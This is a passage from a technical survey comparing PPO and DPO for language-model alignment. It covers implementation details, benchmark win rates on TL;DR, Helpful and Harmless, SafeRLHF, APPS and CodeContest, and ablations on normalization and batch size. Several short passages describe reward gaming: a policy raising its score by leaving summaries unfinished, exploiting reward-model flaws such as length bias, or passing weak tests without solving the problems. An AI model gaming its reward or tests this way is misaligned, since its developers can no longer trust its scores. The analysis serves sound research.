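Several of the details Huang and colleagues list depend on one another, so a single mistake can cause more than one failure. Their code samples 53 tokens for every summary, finds the first end-of-text token and replaces everything after it with padding. The reward model outputs a number at every token, and the code must select the one at the end-of-text token.

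In one example, a 1-billion-parameter PPO model ended its summary with "leave me alone?". The reward model's outputs for those four tokens were −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24, and its output for the end-of-text token was 0.65, which is the correct reward. The code finds this reward by locating the first padding token and stepping back by one. If a developer uses the same token for padding and end-of-text, the search stops at the end-of-text token, and stepping back lands on the question mark. PPO would then receive 0.24. An error of two positions would give it −1.83.

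If sharing the token has also kept the model from learning to stop, most of the summaries it generates during PPO will be unfinished. When each of these gets the same fixed score of −1, the scores don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones. A score of −1 may also be too high to work as a penalty. The largest reward model gave −3.42 to one complete summary from a small starting model, so a model could raise its score by failing to finish.

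Dropout can remove a token's gradient before any training has happened. If PPO records the token's probability as 0.20 and later recomputes it as 0.25, the ratio is 1.25 even though the policy hasn't changed. With a clipping range of 0.2 and a positive advantage, that ratio is clipped and the token contributes no gradient.

DPO has less code where such errors can occur. The shared padding token and dropout can still affect it, but it never reads a reward from a particular position or scores an unfinished response. A group that takes equal care with both methods is therefore more likely to miss an error in its PPO runs than in its DPO runs.

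Huang and colleagues report how accurately their DPO models ranked held-out pairs, but they give no win rates for them. They suspect two further reasons why the DPO models were less accurate than the reward models: DPO's loss applies to every token, while the reward model's applies only to the last, and DPO's loss also contains β. Their reproduction shows that PPO can work well on TL;DR, but not whether DPO would have worked as well from the same starting models.

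### A tie between DPO and PPO, with simpler methods ahead

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared DPO and PPO on summarization using Pythia-6.9B. They mainly argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models, so they also tested simpler forms of reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's output with the reference summaries for 1,000 test posts.

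| Method | Responses sampled per prompt in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 66.6% |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 1 | 70.7% |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% |

The one-point gap between PPO and DPO amounts to about ten summaries, too few to rank the two methods. The gap between PPO and RLOO is more informative because both used the same reward model.

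REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, treats a whole response as one action instead of estimating an advantage for each token. RLOO extends it by sampling $k$ responses to one prompt and comparing each reward with the average of the others. Its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty. Suppose four responses earn 3, 1, 1 and −1. The first gets a weight of 3 − 1/3, or about 2.67, and the last gets −2.67. The other two match the average of their rivals and get zero. With two responses, RLOO raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward. This resembles DPO's update on a preference pair, except that the current policy wrote both responses and the reward model measured the gap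 between them.

RLOO's 77.9% win rate shows that this reward model could support a much better policy than PPO produced. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because RLOO trained on more responses to each prompt, but REINFORCE used only one and still beat PPO by three points. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and they describe no such search for DPO. They also report results for the checkpoint with the highest reward on the test posts, which favours methods trained on that reward. I read the result as a tie between PPO and DPO, with both lightly tuned.

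Their dialogue results give a stronger reason to doubt the PPO implementation. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the win rates were 29.2% for PPO and 39.0% for DPO with Pythia, and 32.0% for PPO and 61.9% for DPO with Llama-7B. The Llama PPO model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO. But vanilla policy gradient, which is PPO with λ set to 1 and the clipped ratio removed, reached 52.3% with Llama. This 20-point gain from simplifying PPO suggests the full version was poorly configured for this task. In separate tests there, reward rose steadily as λ approached 1, and removing the clip did no harm.

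### A large PPO lead on the same dataset

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, found a much larger difference, which they had a theoretical reason to expect. Maximizing the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy from the DPO derivation. They prove that a generalized form of DPO instead minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ when trained on unlimited responses to each prompt.

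The distinction matters only when the model cannot represent the ideal policy $\pi^*$ exactly. The RLHF objective penalizes the policy for writing responses that $\pi^*$ makes unlikely, so the policy tends to concentrate on some of the best ones. The DPO version penalizes it for missing any response that $\pi^*$ makes likely, so it may spread probability onto poor responses in order to cover all the likely ones. The proof is only suggestive about ordinary DPO, because that uses two responses per prompt.

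Ji and colleagues propose EXO, a method that minimizes the first quantity over a small set of responses without reinforcement learning. They tested it on TL;DR with Pythia-2.8B, alongside PPO and two versions of DPO, using GPT-4 as the judge. One version of DPO learned from the dataset's human preference pairs, and the other from several responses by the starting model that a reward model had scored.

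| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the preferred summary in each pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on preference pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| DPO with a reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| EXO on preference pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| EXO with a reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 83.5% | 60.0% |

PPO's win rate against the preferred summaries was more than 21 points higher than ordinary DPO's. This is PPO's clearest win on the original summarization dataset, but DPO may have been a weak baseline. Ji and colleagues used the same settings, including β, for DPO and EXO, and a value that suits one loss may not suit the other. EXO learned from the same fixed pairs as DPO and did slightly better than PPO. The pairs evidently held enough information to train a good summarizer, so fixed data alone cannot explain DPO's 30.5% win rate.

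*MA-RLHF* (2024) tests a version of PPO that groups tokens into larger actions against ordinary PPO and DPO on Gemma-2B. DPO did no better than ordinary PPO on TL;DR but beat it on Helpful and Harmless dialogue. The ranking therefore differed between tasks even with the same implementations, as it had in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests on Pythia.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO's summaries got worse with longer training. It therefore compares DPO after 100,000 samples, a little more than one pass over the TL;DR pairs, with PPO after 300,000. This is reasonable, because DPO could have scored worse if it had been trained for as long as PPO. But since DPO's score depends on the length of training, it is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the researchers decided when to stop.

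### PPO against DPO on fresh responses

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with online DPO. In online DPO, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. The experiment separates the DPO loss from the data it usually learns from, but it cannot test the 2023 claim about DPO on fixed data.

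Noukhovitch and colleagues wanted to speed up training by letting a model learn from slightly outdated responses while it generates new ones. They used TL;DR and Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A reward model of nearly 7 billion parameters, from Huang and colleagues' reproduction, relabelled the preference pairs and evaluated the trained models. Smaller reward models, trained on these labels, guided training. This gave the experiment a known standard of quality, although the standard was based on a model's scores rather than human judgments.

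To control how outdated the responses were, they generated enough for $N$ updates at a time. With $N=1$, every update used responses from the current policy, while with $N=64$ the last update used responses from a policy 63 updates old. PPO did best of the tested methods at $N=1$ but lost much of its advantage as $N$ grew. Online DPO's performance declined far less, and it was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$.

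All the PPO runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against drift from the starting model. Training on older responses slowed progress along the curve without worsening the trade-off. If a study stops every run after the same number of updates, PPO trained on older responses can look like a poor method when it has only made less progress.

PPO also did worse than online DPO in a larger test, which trained a chatbot from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-4o preferred online DPO's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for PPO and 31.8% for the starting model. PPO took more than twice as long to train. Noukhovitch and colleagues lowered PPO's KL coefficient to 0.01 after 0.03 worked badly, and they attribute its lower score to instability and the difficulty of finding the best settings. On grade-school mathematics, online DPO solved 52.2% of problems,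 compared with 50.3% for a PPO model that another group had tuned. PPO's lead at $N=1$ on summarization was evidently not a general advantage over the DPO loss.

### The sentiment result still stands

Ji and colleagues also repeated the IMDb experiment with GPT-2-large, the model used in the DPO paper. The true reward was the log-odds that a classifier assigned to positive sentiment. They evaluated checkpoints on 512 review openings, with four continuations of each, and plotted average reward against KL divergence.

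EXO earned the highest reward at a given KL in both groups of methods, beating DPO among those that learned directly from preference pairs and PPO among those that used a reward model. The EXO paper's discussion doesn't rank PPO against DPO. PPO learned from an estimated reward model, so the experiment did not repeat the 2023 test in which PPO received the classifier's score directly.

The results do show that DPO had room to improve. The version with a reward model did better than ordinary DPO when it was trained on four responses per prompt, but got worse with eight. Ji and colleagues also estimated the ideal policy from 256 continuations of a single review opening. EXO matched it closely on the continuations that the starting model found likely, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. Both findings fit their theory that DPO spreads its probability too widely.

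DPO's 2023 win on sentiment has therefore been neither overturned nor confirmed, and a careful PPO run with the true reward might still beat DPO. This experiment would take little compute because the model is so small.

### Comparing results across the runs

The win rates from TL;DR look like entries in one league table, but they measure different things.

| Source | Model | Judge | Opponent | PPO | DPO |
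|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | GPT-4 | Human-written summary | 57% | 61% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | Human-written summary | nearly 80% (best model) | – |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9B | GPT-4 | Human-written summary | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| Ji and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8B | GPT-4 | Preferred summary in each pair | 52.0% | 30.5% |

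The PPO and DPO figures can be compared within a row, subject to how well each group tuned the two methods, but not across rows. Ji and colleagues measured win rates against the preferred summary from a preference pair, which a stronger model may have written. Their DPO model's 30.5% win rate doesn't mean it wrote worse summaries than one that won 61% of the time against human-written text.

The judge's instructions differ too. Huang and colleagues asked for accuracy, coverage and coherence, which probably favours longer summaries, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues asked for a summary that was "both precise and concise". The two groups used the same size of Pythia model, but their PPO training differed. Ahmadian and colleagues trained on at most about 307,000 responses, less than a third as many as Huang and colleagues, and used a third of the learning rate. Nobody can tell from the published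 scores how much of the 12-point gap comes from better training and how much from the judge.

A model's win rate over its own starting model is somewhat easier to compare across papers, because it partly cancels out differences between base models. GPT-4 preferred Ji and colleagues' PPO summaries to those of their starting model 77% of the time, compared with 68% or 73% for the PPO model in the DPO paper, depending on the prompt. The models and sampling temperatures differed, but the 2023 summarization baseline doesn't look exceptionally weak by this measure.

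## The 2024 Tsinghua study: PPO ahead on dialogue, safety and code

The 2023 DPO paper had no working PPO model for dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained one in 2024 on the same Anthropic dataset, and it beat DPO by a modest margin. They also compared the methods on requests for harmful information and on two sets of programming problems. They concluded in the abstract of the conference version that PPO could surpass other alignment methods "in all cases".

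In the dialogue and safety tests, both methods learned from people's choices between responses. In the programming tests, a program counted as correct if it passed a set of test cases, and PPO received the test results as its reward. A win for PPO on code is therefore not evidence that it learns better from human preferences, as a win on dialogue would be.

The 2024 scores come from Llama 1, Llama 2 and Code Llama, which developers have long since replaced. The scores still allow a comparison of the two methods, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

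### Dialogue: the comparison missing from the 2023 paper

The dialogue test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A public reward model scored each method's answers. DPO averaged 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718.

Iterative DPO, which uses the same loss function as ordinary DPO, closed a little over 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO on this measure. PPO's lead didn't depend on careful tuning. In the conference slides of Xu and colleagues, even plain PPO, without their improvements, scored above 0.70 on this dataset.

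These scores have no natural unit, so a gap of 0.107 doesn't show how often a reader would prefer PPO's answer. The scoring model, OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, also wasn't fully independent of the training data, because its model card lists a tenth of Anthropic's preference data in its training mix. If it and PPO's reward model had learned the same flaws from similar data, such as overrating long answers, PPO would score higher by exploiting them. Ordinary DPO doesn't train against a reward model, so it would gain less from them.

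In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. Human raters preferred PPO by 45% to 29%. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of GPT-4's comparisons and 61% of the human ones. In the 2023 summarization test, people had favoured DPO over PPO by a similar margin, 58% to 42%.

People and GPT-4 agreed on the winner, so PPO's higher reward wasn't just an artefact of the scoring model. But the sample is small, and the two methods would have tied if GPT-4 had switched from PPO to DPO on six of the 100 prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, still reproduces the 42–28–30 split as its empirical evidence that DPO can do worse than PPO.

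Other groups got the opposite ranking on the same dataset. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a Llama model of the same size and found that DPO beat PPO by a wide margin, though their PPO model was probably a weak baseline. *MA-RLHF* also found DPO ahead, using the smaller Gemma-2B. The result from Xu and colleagues is good evidence that PPO can beat DPO on this data, but not that any given PPO run will.

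More recent evidence points to a small advantage for PPO. *TUR-DPO* (2026) introduces a version of DPO that accounts for uncertainty and the structure of a response's reasoning. On single-turn dialogue from this dataset, the new method substantially narrowed ordinary DPO's gap with PPO, but PPO still scored 0.6 percentage points higher. On tasks that rely more on reasoning, the new method matched or beat PPO. The paper suggests that a reward model may capture subtle qualities such as tone, hedging and when to refuse. This is plausible, but a lead this small could easily depend on the settings.

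### Safety: equal on harm, unequal on helpfulness

SafeRLHF is a preference dataset that covers helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A model that refuses every request will never explain how to make a bomb, but it also won't help anyone with a recipe. A safety score therefore means little without a helpfulness score.

Xu and colleagues ran this test with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. They reported how helpful and how harmful the answers were, and what share counted as safe. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but less helpful, and ordinary DPO was less safe than both.

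Iterative DPO produced a model as safe as PPO's by the end of the four rounds shown in the slides, although the paper's abstract reports PPO winning everywhere. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, a trained reward model scored them, and DPO learned from the resulting pairs. The result shows that the DPO loss itself does not prevent a model from learning to avoid harmful answers. PPO's remaining advantage was that it gave up less helpfulness to reach the same level of safety.

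In the Llama 2 test, Xu and colleagues also gave the ordinary DPO model extra supervised fine-tuning and removed some of the preference pairs, because DPO had done poorly without these steps. PPO beat ordinary DPO on safety without either step, which makes its win more impressive.

The extra steps complicate the comparison on helpfulness. Removing pairs in which both answers are unsafe makes sense. If both answers to a request explain how to make a bomb, one is still labelled "preferred", so DPO learns to favour one dangerous answer over another. But Xu and colleagues also tried removing pairs in which both answers were safe, and these include many of the examples from which a model could learn to be useful. They acknowledge in their slides that this filtering discards good data and hurts helpfulness. Some of ordinary DPO's shortfall in helpfulness may therefore come from the filtering and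 not from DPO.

The scores have the same weakness as the dialogue scores, but to a greater degree. Xu and colleagues judged the answers with models released alongside the dataset. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which used the same family of judges, notes that their developers trained both the helpfulness and harmlessness models on SafeRLHF itself. The training signal and the final scores therefore came from the same human labels. A model could score well by learning the quirks of those labels, and PPO and iterative DPO had the most opportunity to do so because both train on a learned reward.

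### APPS: test cases in place of preferences

The programming tests involved no human preferences. APPS contains 10,000 problems at introductory, interview and competition levels, split evenly between training and testing.

Rewards based on test cases are often crude. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) quote a typical rule from earlier work, which gives a program +1 if it passes every test, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it doesn't compile. A program with one typing mistake therefore gets the same reward as one that is wrong throughout. Miao and colleagues argue that this makes PPO a poor fit for code, and that DPO can learn finer distinctions by comparing many pairs. But they didn't run PPO, and Xu and colleagues found that PPO could learn a good deal from test results.

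DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which Xu and colleagues built from programs sorted with the same tests or from solutions in the dataset. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem and two of them pass. The developer can pair either of the two with any of the six failures. If all eight fail, none can serve as the preferred answer, and the developer must skip the problem or get a correct solution elsewhere. PPO doesn't need an outside solution, although training with it also teaches the model little from problems it never solves.

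With the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO raised the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 44.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. Since both methods could use the same tests, a better measure of correctness does not explain PPO's advantage.

PPO did train for longer. It ran for up to 16 epochs, or passes over the training problems, and Xu and colleagues kept the best checkpoint, while DPO ran for one epoch. The epoch counts aren't directly comparable, because PPO writes new programs on every pass, while DPO would see the same pairs again and might overfit to them. But keeping the best of many checkpoints helps if performance drops late in training, and a single epoch offers fewer to choose from. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well DPO would have done with the same freedom to choose when to stop.

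PPO's gain also depended on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO did not beat the starting model. This is consistent with the claim that PPO surpassed other alignment methods, since the starting model had not been trained with one, but for a developer it matters more that the extra training brought no improvement. This may be because a smaller model writes fewer correct programs, which gives PPO fewer successes to reinforce, but Xu and colleagues' result at this size doesn't establish the cause.

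Weak tests are another problem with APPS. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a manual check of one solution to each of 50 APPS problems that a model appeared to have solved. All 50 solutions had passed the available tests, but 60% were wrong. The model had 10,000 tries at each problem, which gave it far more chances to pass by luck than the five tries that Xu and colleagues allowed. Even so, some of PPO's improvement could come from programs that pass the tests without solving the problem, because PPO was trained to pass tests.

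Later tests of other models provide context for the 44.4%. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave each model only one attempt at each APPS problem.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B after PPO | 5 | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 1 | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 1 | 56.6% |
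| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1 | 61.8% |

The evaluations may differ in other details, but all three general-purpose models solved more problems in one attempt than the PPO model did in five. The GPT-4 version tested was already available when Xu and colleagues published. PPO improved an open model that was well behind the best systems at the time.

### CodeContest: a large gain and a total failure

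CodeContest, a dataset from the AlphaCode team, has harder problems and better tests than APPS. The team generated extra test cases, and only 4% of the passing solutions they checked by hand were wrong. High scores on CodeContest are therefore more trustworthy.

The main measure is 10@1k, in which a model writes 1,000 programs for each problem but may submit only ten. The AlphaCode team chose their ten by discarding every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouping the rest by how they behaved on new inputs, and taking one from each of the largest groups. The submissions then had to pass hidden tests.

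PPO brought the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama to 22.4% on this measure, compared with 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode model. The test set has 165 problems, so the difference is about ten problems, 37 against 27. Ordinary DPO scored 0%.

Xu and colleagues presented the PPO score as a new state of the art, but that holds only for a budget of 1,000 programs per problem. The same AlphaCode model reached 25.4% with 10,000 programs and 29.6% with 100,000, still with ten submissions. AlphaCode also started from a different model and used different training, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure the effect of PPO.

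Code Llama may also have seen the problems before. The AlphaCode team trained only on material that appeared before the test problems were published in late 2021. Code Llama came out in 2023, so its training data could have included those problems or discussions of them, which could inflate its score against AlphaCode's. Any such exposure matters less for the comparison between PPO and DPO, because both started from the same Code Llama model.

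DPO scored 0% even though CodeContest provides, on average, hundreds of correct and incorrect human submissions for each training problem, which seems ideal for a method that learns from pairs. The model lost even the ability it had before this training. The zero means that the training broke the model, so it is weak evidence of how well DPO can work. Xu and colleagues concluded in their slides that DPO usually fails on hard tasks such as code generation. Their results support that conclusion only for the way they trained it, and other groups have had more success.

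### DPO can improve code models

Miao and colleagues trained three code models with DPO on programs that each model had written itself. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers randomly paired one that passed the tests with one that failed, which gave about 3,000 pairs. All three models improved on all four benchmarks, so DPO didn't ruin them, but the gains could be small. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Code Llama went from 39.0% to 42.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, which is only six more problems solved.

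They then trained one model on pairs that another had written. CodeQwen still improved, though by less than it had with its own programs. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 74.3% to 73.5% on the MBPP benchmark, while training on its own programs had raised it to 76.5%. The drop is small, but it makes the use of human submissions on CodeContest look risky, since these can be even less like a model's own programs than another model's are. If training on unfamiliar programs is harmful, DPO's failure on CodeContest may be due more to the source of the pairs than to the difficulty of the problems.

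Jiao and colleagues got a small overall improvement on APPS from DPO with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using the model's own programs and the dataset's test cases.

| APPS problems | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 37.8% | 36.2% |
| Interview | 11.6% | 13.3% |
| Competition | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All | 15.4% | 16.3% |

DPO slightly lowered the score on introductory problems, as it had for Xu and colleagues, but raised it on the harder ones. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the model's score stayed at 22.9%.

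Jiao and colleagues achieved larger gains with better tests. The APPS training problems came with about five test cases each. The team generated about ten per problem by having the model write many programs and treating the most common output for each input as correct. With these tests and a variant of DPO that also compares partial solutions, they reached 17.4% overall. When they used only as many generated tests as APPS had originally provided, the score fell to 14.8%, below that of the model before DPO. Two further rounds of training, with problems from other collections, raised the 17.4% score to 19.1%.

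So iterative DPO can improve a model on the benchmark where it made Code Llama worse. Neither Jiao and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues trained a PPO model for comparison, and PPO might have produced larger gains with the same models and tests. But their results do rule out the broader claim that DPO can't improve a model's programming.

### What the code results imply for human preferences

PPO's success on APPS and CodeContest shows that a model can improve by writing programs, running them and reinforcing the ones that work. This training needed no human comparisons of answers and no learned reward model, which is the part most likely to go wrong when PPO learns from people. A policy can't earn a test-based reward with a flattering tone or a long answer. PPO may do less well with a less reliable reward, such as one from a model that agrees with people only part of the time.

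The code results also don't show that checkable tasks require PPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value model. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct and varied how often they sampled new responses from the current model for DPO. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the responses during training, and GPT-4 judged the trained models.

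| Training method | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO on fixed responses | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new responses every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new responses every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, DPO with fresh responses did as well as GRPO, with a 0.6-point gap that was within the margin of error. On open-ended requests, it did better than GRPO, although the ranking reversed on another benchmark when GPT-4o was the judge. DPO on fixed responses was well behind on both kinds of task, so the important difference was between fixed and fresh responses, even where no program could check the answer.

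Unlike Xu and colleagues in their DPO training on code, Lanchantin and colleagues used no solutions from the dataset when every sampled answer to a mathematics problem was wrong. They skipped the problem for that step, so the model learned only from its own answers. This was practical because the starting model already solved nearly half of the Math500 problems. Successes are much rarer in competitive programming. Less than 1% of AlphaCode's programs passed even the example tests, so a developer who skips every unsolved problem may have little left to train on. PPO may well have an advantage on such tasks, but the experiments on code didn't compare it with DPO trained on responses the model had generated this recently.

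The dialogue test matters most to the dispute about human preferences because it used the kind of data both methods were designed for, and people judged the results. The safety test is also relevant, though its judges were trained on the same dataset as the models they judged. The code results are more useful as a check on the 2023 sentiment experiment, in which DPO beat PPO even when PPO received the true reward. On APPS, PPO also received a true reward but beat iterative DPO, so an accurate reward evidently doesn't determine which method does better.

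## Which PPO settings changed the result: normalization, batch size, reference model and KL coefficient

Xu and colleagues reversed the ranking of PPO and iterative DPO on APPS by normalizing the advantages, enlarging the batch and letting the reference model follow the policy. Their ablation, which measures what each part of a method contributes, adds these changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The dialogue column below gives the average score from the OpenAssistant reward model. The other columns give the share of APPS problems that the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved within five attempts.

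| Version of PPO | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

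On dialogue, baseline PPO scored 0.706 without the three changes, already ahead of DPO at 0.611 and iterative DPO at 0.678. The changes account for only 0.012 of PPO's 0.107 lead over DPO.

On code, the same changes took PPO from below the starting model to above it. On introductory problems, normalization alone moved PPO from 16 points behind iterative DPO to about four points ahead. PPO was still half a point below the starting model, and it led only because iterative DPO had fallen further. PPO passed the starting model on these problems only after the larger batch and the moving reference model were added.

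In Xu and colleagues' table, normalization added more than the larger batch at every APPS level, including 20.1 points compared with 4.2 on introductory problems. They write that the larger batch brought the most significant benefit, which is accurate only if recovering the performance lost with the baseline doesn't count as a benefit.

The CodeContest results are less consistent. Baseline PPO solved more problems than the starting model within 10 attempts (4.3% against 0.9%) but fewer within 1,000 (7.7% against 12.0%), which suggests that training made its programs correct more often but less varied. With all three changes, PPO solved 21.4% within 1,000 attempts. Enlarging the batch lowered the 10-attempt score from 6.8% to 5.1%, but this is a drop of only two problems if the scores come from the 117-problem validation split, as the percentages suggest. Choosing checkpoints by validation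 score may have inflated the results for every version of PPO.

### Normalizing the advantages

Normalization shifts and rescales the advantages in a batch:

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{A_t-\mu_A}{\sigma_A+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu_A$ is their mean, $\sigma_A$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four tokens have advantages of 8, 10, 12 and 14. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Without normalization, PPO's objective favors raising the probability of all four tokens, and the largest advantage is only 1.75 times the smallest. With normalization, it favors lowering the probability of the first two and raising that of the last two. This also changes which clipping limit applies to the first two tokens. With a clipping range of 0.2, PPO would have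 stopped raising their probabilities at 1.2 times the original values, but now it stops lowering them at 0.8 times.

Four large positive advantages mean that the value model predicted far too little reward. If its predictions were accurate, the advantages would average about zero and normalization would have little to correct. Normalization therefore mainly helps when the value model is poor or the scale of the rewards varies from batch to batch.

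Xu and colleagues' code reward shows how advantage normalization can matter. A program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 if it didn't. In a simplified case, the value model always predicts 0, all programs are the same length, there is no KL penalty, and one program in ten passes. Without normalization, tokens in passing programs get an advantage of 10 and tokens in failing programs get 0, so the policy learns only from the programs that pass. Across the batch, these advantages have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so normalization changes them to 3 and −0.33, and PPO then discourages the failing programs too.

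When a paper reports "whitening", readers can't tell what it did unless it names the quantity it whitened. Huang and colleagues reproduce a short function from OpenAI's 2019 code called "whiten", which PPO can apply to both advantages and rewards. For advantages, it does what the formula above describes. For rewards, it divides by the standard deviation but keeps the mean, so 8, 10, 12 and 14 become 9.66, 10.55, 11.45 and 12.34, which are all still positive.

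The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that normalization changes the direction of the gradient and that small minibatches give noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation. For independent, normally distributed values, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 18% with 16 values and about 6% with 128, so normalization may work better with a larger batch.

More recent experiments suggest that its benefit depends heavily on the rest of the method. Many of them use GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, gives the usual group-level formula for the $k$-th of $K$ responses:

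$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

The batch-level alternative takes the mean and standard deviation over the responses to all the prompts in the batch.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, tests GRPO with group normalization, minibatch normalization and no normalization. All three performed about equally well and produced responses of similar length. GRPO already compares each response with the average of its group, so training discourages below-average responses even without normalization.

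Dividing by the standard deviation can even do harm. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of responses, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After group normalization, both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a trivial difference in quality counts as much as a large one. In its experiment, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed number, instead of dividing by the standard deviation, led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. That experiment used graded rewards, similar to a reward model's scores. According to the paper, the division is more reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards.

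None of this contradicts the 20-point recovery on APPS, where PPO had a value model and a pass-or-fail reward. But that recovery shows how much normalization helped that particular baseline, and other systems may gain much less from it.

### Rollout batches and update batches

Papers use "batch size" to mean either the rollout batch, which is the number of responses the policy generates before training on them, or the update batch, which is the number used in one gradient step. If the policy generates 512 responses and each step uses 64, there are eight steps before it generates more. By the eighth step, the policy has been updated seven times since it generated the responses.

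Gradient noise falls with the square root of the number of independent responses in a batch, so an update on 512 responses has about a third of the noise of an update on 64. Small batches are especially risky when rewards are rare. If 2% of programs pass their tests, about 27% of batches of 64 contain no working program, while a batch of 512 contains about ten on average. The larger batch helped on APPS but not on dialogue, possibly because the reward model used for dialogue gives every answer a graded score.

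Enlarging only the rollout batch saves time, because hardware can generate many responses at once in little more time than it takes to generate a few. But it doesn't reduce the noise in each step, and it makes the later steps train on responses from an older version of the policy.

Xu and colleagues changed both the rollout batch and the update batch. Their default was a rollout batch of 512 responses, split into four update batches of 128, while the baseline had a batch of 64. If they also split the 64 into four, each baseline update used only 16 responses, and the change made the update batch eight times larger without making the responses any staler.

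They also varied the batch size with the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, and performance rose with it at all three levels of APPS. With a batch of 64, the model scored 33.7% on introductory problems, the same score their benchmark table gives the starting model. The finished PPO model reached 36.4%. They cite the 33.7% when warning that a batch of 64 can make the starting model worse, but the matching scores suggest only that it brought no improvement.

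Ivison and colleagues' PPO beat DPO with normalized advantages and a batch of 64 responses for both rollouts and updates. Their average benchmark score fell when they enlarged the rollout batch. The table below shows the number of responses and steps, calculated from their settings.

| Responses per rollout batch | Responses per gradient step | Steps before new responses | Training time | Average score |
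|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 64 | 8 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 1,024 (two for each of 512 prompts) | 128 | 8 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 1,024 (four for each of 256 prompts) | 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

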